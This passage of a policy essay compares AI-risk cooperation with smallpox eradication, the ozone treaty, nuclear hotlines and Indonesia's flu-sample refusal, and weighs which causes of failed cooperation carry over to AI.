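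Like AI safety, smallpox eradication could fail because of a single weak link, since one country with the disease could reinfect the rest. The weak links were mostly poor countries that wanted to get rid of the disease and needed help. In AI, the weak link may be a well-funded developer that doesn't want help, and nothing equivalent to free vaccine would change its mind.

Cooperation on smallpox vaccine also did not make either side trustworthy in other matters. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that it had produced large quantities of smallpox as a weapon. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating. The campaign's inspectors looked for patients and had no access to military laboratories.

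### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons were chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, far more quickly than in the flu talks, and every UN member state eventually joined. The treaty required much more than samples, because countries had to stop making a profitable product.

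The danger was real and widely shared, but the United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. Substitutes were also within reach, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell them. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced restrictions on trading CFCs with its members.

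Poorer countries still bargained. The 1987 treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out and asked for money. In 1990 governments set up a fund with $160 million for the first three years, and promised another $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Like Indonesia, they withheld something that others needed until they got better terms. The main difference is that rich countries could settle this dispute with a modest sum of money, whereas Indonesia wanted a supply of vaccine for an emergency, when every government would want it too.

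Air measurements helped to enforce the Montreal Protocol because they could reveal violations without factory inspections. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. An AI accident leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, and a company that limits its most capable models has no harmless substitute to sell at a similar profit. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a poor guide to an agreement to hold back on frontier AI.

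### Nuclear accidents and nuclear warnings

Nuclear cooperation is a closer comparison to AI than cooperation against viruses, because the two sides were military rivals and had made the danger themselves. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their governments. Each paid for its own end, and they split the cost of the middle. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and so start a war. Neither agreement involved inspections or payment for the other side's cooperation.

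Shared danger was almost enough to produce cooperation here, because a country gives up little by sending a warning that may prevent a war that would destroy both sides. This is good evidence for the kind of alert channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. It is weaker evidence for routine sharing of test results, where the immediate benefit is smaller and the risk of helping a competitor is greater.

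A Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The disaster therefore led quickly to an agreement on a subject that closely resembles AI incident reporting. But the Soviet Union had first tried to keep the accident quiet, and it failed because its neighbours could measure the radiation. If an AI company successfully hides an accident, its government may never face the same pressure.

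RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes American help with locks for nuclear weapons as a reason to make a rival's AI safer, provided the help doesn't also make the AI more capable. It suggests that protocols for managing risk and reporting incidents may be a safer choice than technical work. It also finds that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

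Payments became more important after the Cold War. From the early 1990s, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in former Soviet states, which helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Russia could hardly have afforded this work, and the United States gained directly from it. China's AI companies can pay for their own safety research, and the United States would not gain directly from funding it.

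Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China was unequal in another way. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that it began after the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States led in every part of the field and China was eager to learn. A country that far ahead can teach with little fear of losing its lead, but the two countries are much closer in AI.

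This cooperation has also weakened. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing about ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both sides still met at the centre in July 2026. The danger of nuclear terrorism remained, so sharing it was evidently not enough to keep the officials talking.

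### The problem of reasoning from one case

Indonesia's refusal became famous partly because it was unusual. One case is enough to disprove the claim that a shared deadly danger always makes cooperation easy, but it can't show how often cooperation fails.

The failure rate depends on which countries are counted. In 2006 the flu network had national centres in 83 countries, and only Indonesia, about 1 percent of the total, formally refused to share. But most of those countries had nothing that others urgently wanted. By the spring of 2007, 12 countries had reported human cases of H5N1, and two of them (about 17 percent), Indonesia and China, had withheld samples at some point. The second figure is more relevant to AI, where only a few parties hold the most important information. With just 12 countries, though, one refusal more or less would change that figure a great deal.

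It is hard to find out how many countries kept sharing during the dispute. Kapczynski's appendix lists the flu sequences in the GISAID database from samples collected between 1995 and October 2016. Adding up the entries shows that 134 of 194 countries had contributed at least one. Indonesia had contributed 215, almost as many as India. These totals cover more than twenty years, so they hide any gap between 2007 and 2011 and make Indonesia look like a regular contributor. A second list counts samples that national laboratories had collected or received, which doesn't show whether they sent any abroad.

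A better measure would be how many useful viruses reached the WHO's laboratories in time for each vaccine decision. Pereyaslov, Zemtsova and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the representativeness of influenza viruses*, examined this for European countries in the 2010–11 and 2011–12 seasons, with 31 January as the deadline. There seems to be no similar worldwide count covering the years before, during and after the dispute.

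Other evidence suggests the damage did not spread far. American officials feared more countries would follow Indonesia, but none formally did. Anne Huvos, who ran the WHO office in charge of the PIP Framework, said the negotiations helped virus sharing resume in the years after 2011. Her account is encouraging, but she was responsible for making the framework succeed.

Failures to share are also easy to miss when no country openly refuses. More than half of African countries had no sequences in the GISAID list, probably more often because they lacked money and equipment than because they refused to share. China's record is hard to classify too, because it sometimes withheld a virus but shared the genetic sequence. Whether that counts as cooperation depends on what the recipient needed.

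Famous successes are no more a fair sample of attempts at cooperation than one famous refusal is. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The WHO also began a worldwide campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, but gave it up in 1969. The direct line between Washington and Moscow is better known than the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

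Even the flu network may make cooperation on AI look easier than it would be. Huvos called preparing for flu a "unique microcosm of mutually supporting interests" because governments need vaccines, and companies need viruses to make them and customers to buy them. AI has no single product that ties the parties together.

### Which causes of failure carry over to AI

The comparison between viruses and AI holds best for distrust. Information about AI is more likely than a flu sample to help a rival, and it is harder to check. Both problems already appear in the redacted assessment of Anthropic's research and in the US–Chinese agreements, which do not require either side to open its laboratories. The successful cases of cooperation fit this explanation, because rivals did best when they shared warnings and vaccine, which revealed little, or made promises that others could check from outside.

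The comparison holds in part for national control. The White House's request to keep new models from British testers showed that a government can interrupt sharing because of where a model was made, though the request was reportedly reversed within weeks. The flu dispute lasted so long because of the legal claim that a country owns any virus that appears on its territory. A similar claim would add little in AI, because governments can already use export law.

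Bargaining over benefits, as Indonesia practised it, carries over least to AI, because the countries that most want a share of AI's benefits have little to withhold. The order of motives is nearly the reverse of that in the flu dispute, where access to vaccines was the strongest.

This ranking is tentative because governments have so far had little AI risk information to bargain over. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their alert channel less than three months ago, and public reports don't show that either has used it. If Beijing began demanding advanced chips in return for warnings, bargaining would matter much more.
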